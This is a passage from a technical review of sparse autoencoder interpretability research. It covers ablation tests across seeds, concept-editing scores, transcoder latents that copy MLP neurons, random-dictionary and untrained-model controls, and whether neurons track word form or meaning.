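### What ablation adds to geometry

Decoder cosine does not measure when two latents are active or what later layers do with their contributions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows that even a perfect cosine can mislead. Li copied trained SAEs and gave each copied latent the encoder of another latent, but left all decoder directions in place. Every original latent therefore had a counterpart in the copy with a decoder cosine of exactly 1. Li tested 640 of these pairs in each of three settings, and removing the counterpart never came close to reproducing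 the effect of removing the original.

The main experiment compares SAEs trained from different seeds on two vision encoders, Meta's DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP. These models cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch at each of twelve layers, much as a language model does for tokens. The experiment has three settings. Two use SAEs with 6,144 latents, at layer 6 of DINOv2 and layer 11 of SigLIP, and the third uses SAEs with 3,072 latents at layer 11 of DINOv2. Li trained five SAEs in each setting and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. Li then paired each sampled latent with one latent in each of the other four SAEs, using one-to-one Hungarian matching by decoder cosine similarity, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

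### The output test

As in effect similarity, let e₁ and e₂ be the changes in output from removing the first latent and its match. Li computes

output error = Σ|e₂ − e₁|² / Σ|e₁|²,

where the sums cover every output vector on 500 images that Li had kept out of training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25.

This is stricter than a high effect similarity. Let s be the effect similarity and r the size of the second effect divided by the size of the first. Expanding the square gives

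output error = 1 + r² − 2rs.

For a given s, the error is lowest when r = s, where it equals 1 − s². A pair therefore needs an effect similarity of at least √0.75 (about 0.87) to pass. Even with a similarity of 1, it fails if the second effect is less than half or more than one and a half times as large as the first. The result can also depend on the order of the latents. If the similarity is 1 and the second effect is exactly half as large as the first, the pair just passes. Swapping the latents makes the second effect twice as large as the first, which raises the error to 1, and the pair fails.

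| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Passed among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAEs | 1,790 (70%) | 89% |

The last column uses the cosine between the two encoder directions as well as the decoder cosine. Its cutoff is similar to the one Paulo and Belrose used to count shared latents. No pair below the cutoff passed in any setting, but many above it failed, including 41% at layer 6 of DINOv2. By this test, counting pairs with close directions overstates how many latents in two SAEs have the same function. The overstatement may be larger or smaller in language models, which Li did not test.

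Feature splitting does not explain most of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted sum of the contributions of all latents in the second SAE, fitting the weights on separate images. Among pairs below the cutoff, the sum succeeded for 2 of 2,048 pairs, 4 of 1,222 and 11 of 544 in the three settings. If the second SAE had divided the first latent's activity among several latents, the sum should have succeeded far more often.

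### Predicting the result at the edited layer

The output test requires running the later layers for every ablation, so Li looked for predictors that need less compute. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li chose these thresholds using a fourth setting, which the comparisons leave out.

The layer rule compares what the two latents add to the activations at the layer where the ablation takes place. It applies the formula for the output error to these contributions instead of the changes in output. With q for the size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first's, this gives

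layer error = 1 + q² − 2q × decoder cosine × co-activation similarity.

The rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. Suppose two latents have equally large activations and a decoder cosine of 0.98. If their co-activation similarity is 0.95, the layer error is 0.14 and the rule predicts a pass. If the similarity is 0.6, the error is 0.82 and the rule predicts a failure, even though the decoder directions have not changed.

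Both rules were accurate. The cosine rule was wrong for 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings, and the layer rule for 34, 23 and 34. At layer 6 of DINOv2, always predicting a failure would have been wrong 304 times. Li devised the layer rule after seeing the test results, which could have made it look more accurate than it was, but it remained more accurate than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents.

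The cosine rule erred mostly by rejecting pairs that passed. In every setting, at least 98% of the pairs it accepted passed. So a very high cosine was good evidence of equivalent function here, but a cosine just above 0.7 was not.

Activations alone were also informative. On the new images, Li tested a rule that used only co-activation similarity. It was wrong for 41, 57 and 45 pairs, compared with 65, 56 and 81 for the cosine rule and 42, 27 and 28 for the layer rule. All these pairs were already the best available matches by decoder cosine, so the result does not show that directions are unnecessary.

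Some of the layer rule's remaining errors probably reflect noise in the output test, whose results differed between the two halves of the scoring images for 28, 41 and 46 pairs. But one error, at layer 11 of DINOv2, persisted on a third set of images. The pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. Under the two formulas, these errors correspond to a similarity between the latents of 0.92 at the edited layer and 0.79 at the output. Only one layer and a final normalisation separate the edited layer from the output, and most of the disagreement was present before the normalisation. This is a mild case of the problem described earlier, in which the Jacobian changes the angle between two contributions.

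Later layers can also reduce disagreement. For five pairs at layer 6, the layer error on the third set of images was above 0.25 but the output error was below it. Across all pairs, the rank correlation between layer error and output error was 0.86 at layer 6, where six layers follow, and 0.98 in the two settings at layer 11. A comparison at the edited layer may therefore be less reliable early in a network.

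### Shuffling only the matches

Even mismatched latents might pass, since ablations at one layer could all change the output in much the same way. To get a baseline, Li drew 128 of the sampled latents in each setting, which have 512 matches in the other SAEs, and tested the matched pairs on new images. In the three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 pairs passed. Li then paired each latent with a match of another sampled latent from the same SAE. Three such shuffles per setting produced 4,608 pairs in total, and none passed.

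Shuffling leaves the trained SAEs, the images and the later layers unchanged, so it tests whether passing depends on which latents are paired, and passing clearly does. The 4,608 pairs reuse 384 latents, so they are not independent. Even if only the latents are treated as independent, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of latents with any passing shuffled pair is about 0.8%.

A shuffled partner is a weak control, however, because it usually points in a different direction and responds to other parts of the image, so it has little chance of reaching an effect similarity of 0.87. Using the second-closest latent, or one that is active on the same patches, would be a harder control and would show whether the test can distinguish the right match from a similar but wrong one.

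Li notes that shuffling the matches also cannot show what training the decoder contributes, because every latent in that control comes from a trained SAE. As a separate control for this, Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random and matched the sampled latents to them. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.

The shuffle also doesn't test meaning. Two latents that both respond to green backgrounds would pass when matched and fail when shuffled, just like two latents for giraffes. Li tried to check meaning by naming latents after the object categories annotated in the images. A latent got a name only if one category's outlines covered at least half of its activation, and more than nine in ten latents got none. Among pairs in which both latents had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. There are too few named pairs for a firm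 conclusion, but they give no sign that latents with the same name are more likely to have the same effect.

### Changing the concept instead of the latent

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested the link between latents and annotated concepts more directly. They matched latents to concepts, then edited those concepts in images to see how the latents changed. An ablation works in the opposite direction, changing a latent to see how it affects the model's behavior.

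They trained SAEs on image vectors from DINOv2 and from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions. The concepts were 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and 80 categories of everyday objects. They scored each match by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images activating the latent that show the concept) and recall (the share of images showing the concept that activate the latent).

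Because one concept may be split across several latents, Klotz and colleagues also matched concepts to groups of up to three latents. After choosing a latent, they removed the concept's images that it covered and looked for the latent that best matched the rest. A group counts as active if any of its latents is active. The matching score is the average F1 over all concepts minus the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary produces more matches by chance.

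A latent can have a high matching score because it responds to something that merely accompanies the concept. The four top images for one latent matched to "sports ball" all concerned tennis, but one had no visible ball and no ball label. To detect such latents, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one object is missing from the second picture.

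The perturbation score measures whether the matched latents switch on and off with the concept:

perturbation score = change in activity for the added concept − change in activity for the removed concept.

Suppose that 100 edits replace a solid belly with a striped one. The latents matched to "striped" are active on 20 of the original pictures and 70 of the edited ones, a change of +0.5. The latents matched to "solid" are active on 80 of the originals and 50 of the edited pictures, a change of −0.3. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. In the everyday scenes, the edits only remove objects, so the first term is zero.

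Klotz and colleagues correlated the matching score with the perturbation score across four types of SAE at six dictionary sizes, using CLIP. The correlation was positive for birds with every matching method. For everyday scenes, it was near zero when a concept could be matched to a group of latents and negative when it could be matched to only one. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they do not show whether better-matched latents within one SAE are more likely to respond correctly to an edit.

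The two scores diverged as dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. For everyday scenes, the matching score rose and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. The perturbation score also rose at first but then fell for three of the four SAE types. On birds, the matching score of TopK SAEs kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while their perturbation score peaked early and then dropped sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2, so it depends partly on the model.

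One explanation is that a larger dictionary contains more specialised latents, some of which respond to things that often appear with the concept. Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE corrects for accidental matches with random latents, but not for learned associations such as the one between balls and tennis courts.

The perturbation score has its own weaknesses. Latents that an edit should not have affected still switched on or off in about 21% of cases for bird attributes and about 12% for everyday objects. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Switches on and off partly cancel in the score, but they suggest that the edits alter more than the intended concept or that the latents are sensitive to small changes.

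A latent can also respond as expected to an edit even though it is too general. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" were most active on birds with orange plumage, even when only the underside was orange. Turning a bird's back orange would probably activate them, which would be scored as a success. Detecting the error would require a second edit that adds orange somewhere else.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

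In a study of language models, geometric agreement did give information about function. The candidates were neurons in the feedforward layers, or MLPs, which transform each token's activation separately. Each MLP neuron has input weights, which determine when it is active, and output weights, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activation.

A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each latent has an encoder direction that acts on the input and a decoder direction that contributes to the predicted output, just as a neuron has input and output weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared latents with neurons in 13 published transcoders. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7,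 with the input and output weights, respectively, of the same neuron. Each neuron in these models has two sets of input weights, so the comparison uses their sum or difference, depending on the sign of the neuron's activation.

About two thirds of the way through Google's Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. They were active much more often than other latents and accounted for 57.9 to 82.8% of all activations. The matches are far closer than chance would produce between random isotropic directions. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560-dimensional activations, a cosine of 0.6 is about 30 standard deviations from zero. A neuron's activation also predicted when the matching latent was active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977.

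Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the Jacobian of the transcoder with that of the MLP. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and each term is the product of the neuron's output weights and the gradient of its activation. The transcoder's Jacobian is

J = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ,

where the sum covers the active latents. The two Jacobians' alignment is the cosine between them, treating each matrix as one long vector. In Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3 for the full transcoder. Keeping only the neuron features gave about the same value, and keeping only the other latents gave about 0.05.

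Part of this result follows from the definition. The cosine between two terms of this kind is the cosine of their output parts times the cosine of their input parts. A latent with a cosine of 0.7 to a neuron on both the input and output sides therefore has a cosine of about 0.49 with that neuron's term, if the neuron's gradient follows the weights used in the comparison. The more informative finding is that the remaining latents add almost nothing, although they form most of the dictionary and help the transcoder reconstruct the MLP's output. An alignment of 0.3 is also modest. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the most active neurons gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

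The Jacobian describes only small changes, and removing a whole latent can be a large change. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not test faithfulness under interventions in general, but they did ablate latents in one case. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Removing the contributions of the neuron features that match those neurons reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other transcoder latents had a strong effect.

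A match with a neuron may also help explain why some latents reappear across seeds. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed. Among latents with a close counterpart in the other transcoder, 78% were neuron features in dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, and 48% were in dictionaries of about a million. A neuron's weights, unlike the other directions in a dictionary, are a fixed part of the model, so every training run can find them.

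### Causal effects of word detectors

A neuron can be a real part of the computation and still track a surface property of the text, such as formatting. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight transcoder latents in Gemma 3 4B that peak at particular character positions within a line, information that helps a model predict line breaks. Seven had nearly the same response curve as a single neuron, and most of these also matched the neuron's weights.

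Latents for word forms can be just as effective. Liu and Deng's ablations confirmed the influence of both latents that promote spelling variants and latents that promote related words. The two identical "bank" latents from the earlier example would also pass the output test.

Even a lexical latent and a semantic one can pass the output test as equivalent. Suppose one SAE has a latent for the word "bank" and another has a latent with the same direction that is active on the word only in its financial sense. If 5% of the uses in the test texts concern rivers, and every use has an equally large effect, the two ablations differ only on that 5%. The output error is 0.05, far below the limit of 0.25. The pair would pass until more than a quarter of the uses concerned rivers. On the river sentences alone, ablating the second latent changes nothing, so the output error is 1.

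## Random dictionaries as controls

An SAE can serve as a reference for other directions only if its latents reflect something that the language model learned. Researchers can test this by replacing part of the SAE, or the language model's weights, with random numbers and seeing which scores fall. Scores that do not fall cannot show that a latent is a real feature, so if a latent is supported only by those scores, matching it cannot show that another direction is a real feature either.

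### Good reconstruction without the true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, at varying strengths. Earlier synthetic tests, such as the one by Song and colleagues, typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE with the correct settings of 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. They then looked for true features whose cosine with some decoder direction exceeded 0.8. By chance, a feature's highest cosine with any decoder direction would be about 0.34.

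When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but one of those three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, while the other three let the number vary. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to this stricter limit.

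A dictionary of 3,200 directions can reconstruct activations even if none of the directions are right. If the nearest one has a cosine of 0.34 with an activation, it captures 12% of the activation's squared length. If 20 directions were chosen one after another and each captured 12% of what was left, only about 8% of the squared length would remain. A real SAE does worse because its encoder has to choose all 20 latents at once.

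In a second version, the rarest features appeared in about 3 of every million inputs and the most common in about 6 of every hundred. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them frequent ones. These shares overstate the failure. The frequencies in the design imply that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%, so TopK missed mainly features that hardly ever occurred. The version with equally common features is stronger evidence against using reconstruction as a test, because rarity cannot explain the failure there.

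These features were independent of one another, unlike those of real text. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average maximum cosine of 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the number of active latents. The Matryoshka type, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, averaged only 0.31 or 0.38 while explaining 77% or 84% of the variance.

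### Freezing parts of an SAE

Real activations have no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. They used three controls:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Training adjusts the encoder, and so determines when each latent is active.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions that never change. Training adjusts only the thresholds above which latents become active, and the decoder directions.
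- The softly frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but they can move as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The interpretability score, much like Paulo and Belrose's, measures how accurately a language model can predict from a latent's description which passages activate it. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent for a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, can classify texts, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing replaces selected latent activations for one word with those for another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan. Its score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

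The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents were:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs. They cite scores of 0.87 for the controls and 0.90 for the SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. But the controls' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the softly frozen one, and no single control came that close to the SAEs on both.

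"Match" also overstates how close the results were. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across two models. Each SAE had only three seeds, which gives a test little power, so the other 19 comparisons do not show that the scores are equal. The frozen encoder did worst, and was significantly worse than the trained SAE in 11 of 12 probing comparisons. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Random activation patterns thus reduced interpretability far more than nearly random decoder directions, which averaged 0.88.

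Editing scores near 0.5 cannot distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one. An edit that changed nothing should score about 0.5, because it would leave every other attribute intact but miss every intended change. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls 0.49 to 0.51. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, training failed for one frozen decoder, which explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The editing result at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is more informative because the trained SAE scored well above 0.5 and the softly frozen decoder matched it.

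### What the softly frozen decoder can learn

The softly frozen decoder is the most successful control, but also the least random. Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 are 37 degrees apart. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction r, and a property that the model represents lies along g, which is perpendicular to r. Training can move the decoder direction to

d = 0.8r + 0.6g,

which has a cosine of 0.6 with g. By chance, the maximum cosine between g and the 73,728 starting directions would be about 0.09. Several latents together can do better still. If four latents with perpendicular starting directions all learn the same g, the sum of their decoder directions has a cosine of 0.83 with it, because the random parts partly cancel.

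Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any latent. This rules out exact alignment but not a cosine of 0.6. They attribute the control's success to "vanishingly small adjustments", but a shift of 37 degrees is not small. It also had a large effect on reconstruction. With the same kind of random start, a fully frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance, a softly frozen one 79% and a trained one 85%. The limited movement closed 84% of the gap between the fully frozen and trained decoders. Even when the directions had to keep a cosine of 0.95 with their starting values, the SAE explained 69%.

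The softly frozen decoder therefore does learn. Its high scores show that an SAE can score well even if none of its decoder directions coincides with a feature, but not that the tests reward random directions. The same may be true of ordinary SAEs. In one run, an SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. *Feature Lottery?* also found that trained directions stayed close to their random starting points.

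If trained latents keep a large random part, decoder cosine understates what SAEs have in common. Suppose two SAEs with different seeds each have a latent of the form 0.8r + 0.6g, with the same g but perpendicular random parts r. The cosine between these latents is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a cutoff of 0.7, they would count as unrelated, although both SAEs learned g. This could account for some of the disagreement between seeds, though nobody has measured how much.

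### SAEs trained on untrained models

Freezing the SAE leaves the language model intact, so a frozen SAE still works with activations full of learned structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

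- the trained model
- a model with all weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with a new random vector for every token occurrence, so that even two instances of the same word had nothing in common.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and then used each description to judge whether passages had the right tokens marked. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC of these judgements was about as high for the random models as for the trained one, except in the last version, where words had no consistent vector and the AUROC was near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smaller Pythia models.

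An SAE can learn interpretable latents from an untrained transformer because text is itself sparse. Each position contains only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens, and the same tokens recur. An untrained transformer assigns each token a fixed random vector. Its layers add their outputs to this vector rather than replacing it, so the activations for "bank" remain similar wherever the word appears. The SAE can then reconstruct these activations with fewer active latents by giving "bank" a latent of its own, which a language model will correctly describe as responding to the word "bank".

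Random weights need not destroy such structure. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions,

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wa = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₘ(Wdₘ).

A linear layer changes the directions but not their coefficients, which stay just as sparse. Real layers are not linear, and Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that small random networks can make their inputs look sparser. Even unstructured random inputs came out nearly as sparse as structured ones. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of text or add to it.

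Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they used entropy to measure how a latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, but was lower and did not rise in random models, where latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. But high entropy does not show that a latent tracks meaning. A latent that responds to an arbitrary list of words would also have high entropy, as did the latents of the version without consistent word vectors.

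Other studies separated trained from random models more easily. As Heap and colleagues recount, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automatic interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. This fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data.

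Korznikov and colleagues have since cited this result as evidence that SAEs find "spurious features". Heap and colleagues more cautiously suggest that an SAE may faithfully describe the little that a random network computes. That seems right for a latent that detects "bank", since it correctly describes the activations, but its high score is not evidence that the model has learned anything about banks.

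### A task on which the random dictionary lost

The best evidence for trained dictionaries comes from a task that uses all their latents at once. Yang, Meng and colleagues used SAEs to find counterparts in independently built systems in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026). Counterparts might be, for example, the same theorem stated in the proof language Lean 4 and in Metamath, or a class called "TrainStation" in one database and "RailwayStation" in another.

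Their method runs each item through Gemma-2-9B, records the activations of the 131,072 latents in a Gemma Scope SAE and averages them over the item's tokens. It then multiplies each latent's average by a rarity weight,

weight = log(N / (1 + n)),

where N is the number of items in a reference collection and n is the number that activate the latent. The weight is set to zero if this is negative. A latent that is active on every item therefore has no influence. The method ranks the candidates by the cosine between their weighted lists of activations and the query's. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on.

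For the control, Yang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with the same number of random directions of length 1. They set a single threshold so that the random dictionary had almost as many active latents per token as the SAE (122.6 compared with 127.8), and kept all other steps the same. After obtaining their main results but before running the control, they wrote down how they would interpret it. They would keep their claim about SAEs if the trained SAE did significantly better on at least 12 of 16 rows of results. If the random dictionary was within noise of the SAE on at least 8, they would credit the rarity weights instead.

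The trained SAE was significantly ahead in 16 of the 17 comparisons that they finally tested, and the other, on programs in C#, was a tie. The comparisons are not independent, since some use the same data with a different score or language. But the margins, which appear in the last two columns for some of the tasks, were often large:

| Task | Random, unweighted | Trained, unweighted | Random, weighted | Trained, weighted |
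|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.845 | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.156 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.484 | 0.493 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.429 | 0.449 | 0.417 | 0.464 |
| Table columns | 0.654 | 0.685 | 0.647 | 0.856 |
| Database classes, NELL to DBpedia | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.482 | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.754 |

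On two biomedical tasks outside the table, matching disease terms and matching mouse with human anatomy, the weighted margins were 0.125 and 0.098.

The control could have been stronger. It matched the average number of active latents but not how unevenly activity is spread over them. It also had no offset and used a single threshold for all latents, whereas the real SAE learned one for each. If all activations share a large common component, the same random latents may be active on nearly every item, and the rarity weights would then remove most of what the random dictionary recorded. Subtracting the average activation first would show how much of the margin comes from this effect.

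A trained dictionary was also unnecessary for some tasks. Yang and colleagues tried whitening, which uses no SAE and rescales the original activations so that they vary equally in all directions. It scored 0.989 on the NELL classes, slightly above the trained SAE's 0.976, but scored at least 0.1 lower than the SAE on Metamath and HOL Light.

### Why the outcome depends on the task

On HOL Light, the trained dictionary scores well above the random one only when activations are weighted by rarity. Without the weights, the two score nearly the same, at 0.493 and 0.484. With them, the trained dictionary rises to 0.898 and the random one falls to 0.349. A researcher who used only unweighted activations would have concluded that training the SAE made no difference on HOL Light and did harm on Chinese terms.

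The trained SAE seems to collect what all items share in a few very common latents. In the correct matches that Yang and colleagues examined, a latent labelled "mathematical or programming notation" was among the five largest contributors 99% of the time when latents were unweighted, and never when they were weighted. A random latent responds to a mixture of common and specific content, so weighting individual latents cannot separate the two. The trained SAE's advantage therefore appears only when a task relies on individual latents being specific.

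Symbolic matching is a harder test for a random dictionary than sparse probing, causal editing or interpretability scoring. Sparse probing picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and a large random dictionary is likely to contain some that correlate with the concept, especially if activations fill few dimensions. Causal editing can combine many latents, so no single latent needs to match the concept. A latent can get a high interpretability score for any activation pattern that is easy to describe, such as firing on a single word. Symbolic matching doesn't select latents for each query, so every irrelevant latent that remains active can raise the rank of a wrong candidate.

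The two studies also randomised different parts of the SAE. Yang and colleagues made the encoder random, as Korznikov and colleagues did in the control that performed worst on interpretability and probing. The controls that came closest to trained SAEs all had learned encoders. Together, the results suggest that the benefit of training comes more from learning when each latent is active than from learning the exact direction of its decoder, though the studies used different tasks and SAEs.

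### Controls for a matched direction

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe and found an SAE latent that agrees with it. If the evidence is a decoder cosine, comparing against an SAE with a frozen random decoder adds little, because that SAE's maximum cosine with the probe is just the chance value. The comparison is more useful for co-activation similarity, because the frozen-decoder SAE's latents have still learned when to be active. The researcher would search each SAE for the latent that best matches the probe's score, so that both have the same number of chances. If the frozen-decoder SAE's best latent matches about as well, the agreement does not depend on the trained SAE having learned a direction for the concept.

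The softly frozen decoder helps to interpret moderate cosines. If its 73,728 latents start in uniformly random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the latent that starts closest to a given direction could reach a cosine of about 0.67 with it. A cosine of 0.6 with a trained latent could therefore come from a decoder direction that is still mostly random, but a cosine of 0.9 could not.

When the encoder is frozen, a latent's decoder direction has to fit whatever inputs activate it, so it tends to align partly with directions that many activations share. If the probe matches one of these decoder directions as closely as it matches the trained latent, the match probably reflects a common direction in the activations rather than the concept.

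Training these controls takes time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each SAE. A random encoder of equal width and sparsity needs no training, only a threshold, so it suits published SAEs. But it has no decoder, so it can only be used to compare activity.

The synthetic results matter most when the researcher finds no match. All four types missed most of the rare features, so a probe for a rare concept could be correct and still have no close latent. A match can also mislead. When the features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features, so almost any of its latents that a probe agreed with would have been something other than a true feature.

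An untrained model is the most direct control for whether the match concerns words or meanings. Its activations lie in an unrelated space, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison with a new probe, trained on the same labelled texts, and a new SAE, both using the untrained model's activations. If a word such as "bank" is enough to predict the label, the new probe and SAE may agree as well as the original pair did, and the words in the texts are then enough to explain the original match. If the agreement appears only in the trained model, training produced it, but the model could still have learned only a spelling pattern or a fixed phrase.

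## One word with two meanings: separating word form from sense

Repeating a comparison on an untrained model requires a new probe and a new SAE. Words with two meanings allow a test within the original model, because the meaning changes while the word stays the same. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ran such a test with 407 English words and nine language models.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, in which a model has more features than neurons, so several features share each neuron. Ait Hou and Hwa suspected a simpler cause in many cases. A neuron that is active in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers may be responding to the word "bank", which occurs in both.

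### Four kinds of sentence pair

The study compares sentences in pairs and varies two things: whether the two sentences share a word, and whether they share a meaning. Suppose that the first sentence is "She asked about a loan at the bank". The second could be any of these:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | He paid the cheque into his bank. | The boat drifted towards the bank. |
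| Different word | He owed the money to a lender. | The cat slept on the sofa. |

If neurons mainly track words, their activations at "bank" in the loan sentence should be more similar to those at "bank" in the boat sentence than to those at "lender". If they mainly track meanings, the opposite should hold.

Ait Hou and Hwa took their sentences from SemCor, a corpus in which human annotators marked the sense of each word. They chose 407 nouns and verbs that have two clearly different senses, with an average of about ten sentences per sense. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the neurons in every feedforward layer at the chosen word's last token. They then compared pairs of sentences by computing the cosine between their activations. Only 251 of the words had a synonym that occurred often enough in the corpus, so the comparison between shared words and shared meanings uses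 only those.

### The lexical contribution ratio

The study condenses the four averages into one number:

R = (similarity with only the word shared − similarity with only the meaning shared) / (similarity with both shared − similarity with neither shared).

For illustration, suppose that the average cosine is 0.60 when the sentences share both word and meaning, 0.50 when they share only the word, 0.30 when they share only the meaning, and 0.20 when they share neither. Then

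R = (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.5.

In this example, sharing the word adds w = 0.30 to the similarity, whether or not the meaning is the same, and sharing the meaning adds m = 0.10, whether or not the word is the same. When the two effects add up like this, the ratio is

R = (w − m) / (w + m).

A ratio R of 0 therefore means that word and meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 1 means that only the word matters. The word's share of the total effect is (1 + R)/2, which is 75% here.

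This reading fails if the effect of sharing a word depends on whether the meaning is also shared. Ait Hou and Hwa report that this interaction is below 0.04 in absolute value in all models, and they consider it small. But in LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity is 0.117 for pairs that share only the word and 0.076 for pairs that share only the meaning. These differ by only 0.041, so under that bound the interaction could be nearly as large as the difference.

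Imperfect synonyms also push the ratio up, because two synonyms rarely match in meaning as exactly as a repeated word matches in form. If "lender" shares only part of the meaning of "bank", the pair will look less similar than a pair with identical meanings, and word form will seem more important than it is.

### Results in nine models

In all nine models and at every layer, the pairs that shared only a word were more similar on average than the pairs that shared only a meaning. The models range from BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA-2-70B. The newest date from 2023, and later models may separate meanings better.

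The ratio was highest at the first layer in most models and fell with depth. The table also gives its value for the token embeddings, before the model has processed them:

| Model | Token embeddings | Layer 0 | Lowest layer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
| BERT-base | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |
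| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
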